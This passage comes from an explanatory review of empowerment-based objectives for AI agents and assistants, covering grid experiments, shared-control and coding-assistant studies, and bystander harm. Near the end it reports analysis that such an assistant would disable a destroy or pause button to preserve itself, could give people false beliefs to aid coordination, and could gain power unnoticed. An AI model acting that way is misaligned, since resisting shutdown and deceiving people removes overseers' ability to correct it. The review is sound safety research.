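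In the same special case, too much weight on empowerment makes the agent worse at the task. Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, with α = 1. It picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), which is over 99.9% when β = 0.1, 73% when β = 1, and 55%, close to chance, when β = 5.

### When an agent stops short of its goal

In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani treat the task as a constraint. They define goal-directed empowerment as the maximum mutual information between action sequences and end states, taken over probability distributions of action sequences with an average task value at or above a set minimum. To calculate it, they include a factor e^(μQ) in each update of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, where Q is the sequence's task value and μ sets the task's weight.

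The experiments used grids where a move goes sideways one time in five and each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches its goal. On a nine-by-nine grid with a two-step horizon, the average empowerment with μ = 0 was 1.93 bits, and choosing two steps for their information alone added an average of 1.78 steps. As μ increased, both numbers fell towards zero because there were fewer good ways to reach the goal. With μ = 0.25, the agent always reached the goal, but it went through open areas where it could.

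The figure of 1.78 steps understates the possible loss, because the calculation assumes that the agent heads straight for the goal after its first two steps. An agent that keeps giving even slightly too much weight to empowerment may never reach the goal. In a grid where the shortest route went through a narrow tunnel, an agent with μ = 0.03 stopped at the entrance, and one with μ = 0.04 stopped one cell inside. The agent did not go through and reach the goal from everywhere until μ was much higher, at 0.17. Agents also stopped short of a goal at the edge of the map.

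Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as a way to avoid committing fully to a goal that might change. They argue that this helps when goals change often and unexpectedly, because a central position can be useful for the next goal as well as the present one.

Whether an agent should wait before pursuing its goal depends on how likely the goal is to change and whether the agent can turn back. Suppose an agent stands between two corridors, each ten steps long. Its goal is at the end of the left one, but with probability p it will learn after ten steps that the goal has moved to the end of the right one. If it sets off at once, it needs 10 steps when the goal stays and 30 when it moves, for an average of 10 + 20p. If it waits, it always needs 20, so waiting is better only if p is above one half. If the left corridor has a one-way door, however, an agent that sets off too early may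 never reach the new goal, and a much smaller chance of a change is enough to justify waiting.

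## Whether maximizing a person's empowerment avoids the danger

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment seeks control for itself. But a designer can compute empowerment from anyone's actions, and so could reward an assistant for a person's empowerment instead. The assistant would clear paths and fetch keys to give the person more options.

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what the person wants. Assistants usually infer a person's goal from the person's behaviour, and they can do harm if they guess wrong.

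### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a working method in *AvE*. Earlier researchers had discussed it for computer characters that accompany a player in a game, but Du and colleagues believe they were the first to use it successfully with real people.

In the paper's introductory example, a robot operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot that infers goals guesses B and opens the wrong door. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

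The test used a grid where a simulated person is surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant can move. Each kind of assistant had 100 trials, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Success from a corner | Success from the centre | Steps from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
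| Infers the goal from all cells | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment avoided this, but the person took nearly twice as many steps with it as with an assistant that had a short, correct list of goals.

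Calculating empowerment was too slow for experiments with people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the end states that random actions produce. They used this measure to train an assistant that shared control of a simulated Moon lander with a person. The assistant learned to stabilize the lander, and people landed successfully more often.

### Estimating a person's influence

Random actions are a poor guide to what a person can do in a complicated environment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimate effective empowerment, the influence of the actions the person actually takes. The assistant maximizes

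E[ Σ γᵗ I(A_H; S₊ | sₜ) ]

where A_H is the person's action and S₊ is a later state. Like EELMA, the method subtracts a score that leaves out the action from one that includes it, but here the difference becomes another agent's reward:

r = (φ(s,a_R,a_H) − φ′(s,a_R))·ψ(s₊)

Three networks learn these representations. φ represents the current state and both agents' actions, φ′ leaves out the person's action, and ψ represents the later state.

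Effective empowerment partly solves the problem of useless controls. In the earlier choice between four rooms and seven switches, a person who only wants to enter a room ignores the switches, so the person's effective empowerment is zero with the switches and 2 bits with the rooms.

However, effective empowerment also depends on how predictable the person is. Someone who can open either of two doors has 1 bit of effective empowerment if they choose each equally often, but only 0.47 bits if they choose the left door nine times in ten. The assistant therefore has a reason to prefer situations where the person is undecided, even if their options are the same.

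Myers and colleagues prove a link between this objective and the person's own reward J, averaged over the rewards the person might have:

J ≥ (e/β) √(effective empowerment)

The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value). It also assumes that every state is reachable, the horizon is long enough, and the possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states. The last assumption again treats all outcomes as equally likely to matter. The result is only a lower bound, so an assistant could increase effective empowerment while reducing the person's actual reward. For a given amount of empowerment, the guarantee also gets weaker as the person gets more rational, because β is in the denominator.

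The experiments used simulated people. On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the old and new methods eventually did about equally well. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and the old one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant worked with a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred rewards and 5 for the old method. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins.

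### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer.

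The training data consist of finished programs. From a random point in a program, the method takes the longest continuation that a language model q finds sufficiently likely:

−log₂ q(continuation | text so far) < η

Suppose the next four tokens (short pieces of text) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.85, and all four have 0.34. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

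The method relates to empowerment because a person's next token can't carry more information about the future text than its own entropy. Typing predictable text therefore gives the person little influence. But an unpredictable choice isn't necessarily important. A variable's name can be as hard to predict as the choice of algorithm, and the method would stop at either.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model, Gemma-3-27B, playing the programmer. Gemma solved more of the 554 competitive programming problems with Empower than with any other assistant they tried. When the assistant model was Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma's success rate with Empower was more than double its rate with the best alternative. Gemma had also written the training programs, which could have made it unusually easy to assist, but Empower still gave the highest success rate when a different model played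 the programmer.

They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
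| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. Although people accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, they accepted fewer in total, about 17 each rather than 21.

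This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence that empowerment explains the preference, because the untrained model had no comparable rule for when to stop. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues also chose a much looser threshold (η = 4) for this study than they used in the simulations. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which they note often differ from ordinary code in style and difficulty.

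### People outside the calculation

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant's reward depends only on the user.

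Yang and colleagues measure harm by the bystander's effective empowerment, calculated three steps ahead and summed over the episode. They count the bystander as disempowered if this total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and compared two objectives.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when it maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
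|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. In others, it left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not benefit the user. The second case counts as harm because an assistant that acted at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by moving the box.

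The percentages show how often the bystander lost control, not how much. An assistant as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%, so harm is common in these grids but is not the usual result of maximizing empowerment. Inferring the user's goal was no safer, and it was clearly less safe with the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them interfering, whereas the empowerment calculation treated the bystander's moves as random.

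They also prove that the bystander must lose control overall if the assistant chooses harmful trade-offs often enough. The condition is ηδ > ε, where η is the extra weight the assistant gives to such choices, δ is the least control the bystander loses from each, and ε is the most control the bystander can gain in other ways. The proof mostly consists of adding up these losses and gains, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will make such choices.

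Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment only partly solves the problem. In a further set of 110 layouts with keys, the original objective disempowered the bystander in 106, a much higher rate than before. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The assistant can still sacrifice one person's empowerment for the other's, because 3 bits for the user and none for the bystander gives a higher total than 1.4 bits each.

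### Counting everyone's ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace both the measure and the sum. They use individual power, which counts the goals a person could attain, and combine the powers W of all the people affected:

U = −(Σ 2^(−W))^η

The exponent η is slightly above 1, which discourages the assistant from trading power now for power later. The total inside the brackets is 1.125 when one person has 3 bits and another has none, and 0.76 when each has 1.4 bits. The assistant prefers the smaller total, and so the equal split. The total is at most 1 if both people have at least 1 bit and above 1 if either has none, so no gain for one person can make up for taking the other's last bit.

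The assistant adds up U over the future and maximizes the total only softly, choosing each action with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's long-term value. With β = 5 and two actions worth −1 and −2, it picks the better one 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham hope soft maximization limits the damage if their measure misses some important aspect of power.

This requires much more of the assistant's world model than Myers and colleagues' method does. The assistant doesn't guess anyone's actual goal, but it needs a wide set of possible goals for each person and the probability of every consequence of its actions. It also needs a model of how people behave, including their habits, mistakes, social norms and expectations of each other. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and lead to wishful thinking. For example,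 an assistant that overestimated people's competence could score well by giving them options they can't use.

Modelling a person's mistakes gives the assistant a reason to limit the options it offers, though. An assistant that maximizes potential empowerment offers as many options as possible, but too many make it harder for the person to choose the right one. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β now measures the person's rationality and ζ is the preference for reliable control. If both equal 2, the assistant offers about six options.

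The only learning experiment used a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The conclusions about larger groups come from analysing simple models.

### Which risks move and which remain

Maximizing a person's empowerment removes one motive for an assistant to expand its own options, because they no longer count as a reward. But the flaws in the measure now affect the person. For example, an assistant that maximizes potential empowerment has a reason to stop a traveller from using a ticket valid for any of eight cities, because choosing one gives up the other seven. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to prevent a couple from having a child just because they would have fewer choices of holiday. They also point out that someone could choose to empower only a favoured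 group, or reverse the sign of the reward to weaken an opponent.

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment still has instrumental reasons to seek power. It can't help people after it has been destroyed, so it has a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to disable a destroy button unless it thinks people are very unlikely to press it, and possibly to disable a pause button too. Suppose a person can attain eight goals with the assistant's help and two without it, and a working destroy button adds a ninth. With η = 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the assistant does better to disable the button if it expects the person to press it more than about once in 2,700 steps.

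Heitzig and Potham also expect that the assistant might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. It could also gain power unintentionally, for instance by doing research for them that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't penalize a growing gap between the assistant's power and people's.

Ellis and colleagues write that their methods don't risk creating a power-seeking agent because the methods focus on human-AI collaboration. This is reasonable for their coding assistant, but mainly because the assistant learns to copy short, predictable pieces of text and doesn't plan. An assistant that planned far ahead to empower the same programmer would have the instrumental reasons to seek power that Heitzig and Potham describe.

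Measuring people's power doesn't create these incentives unless someone also trains an assistant to maximize that measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using interaction logs to monitor how much power users keep. They describe the estimate as a measurement, not a training signal, and don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.
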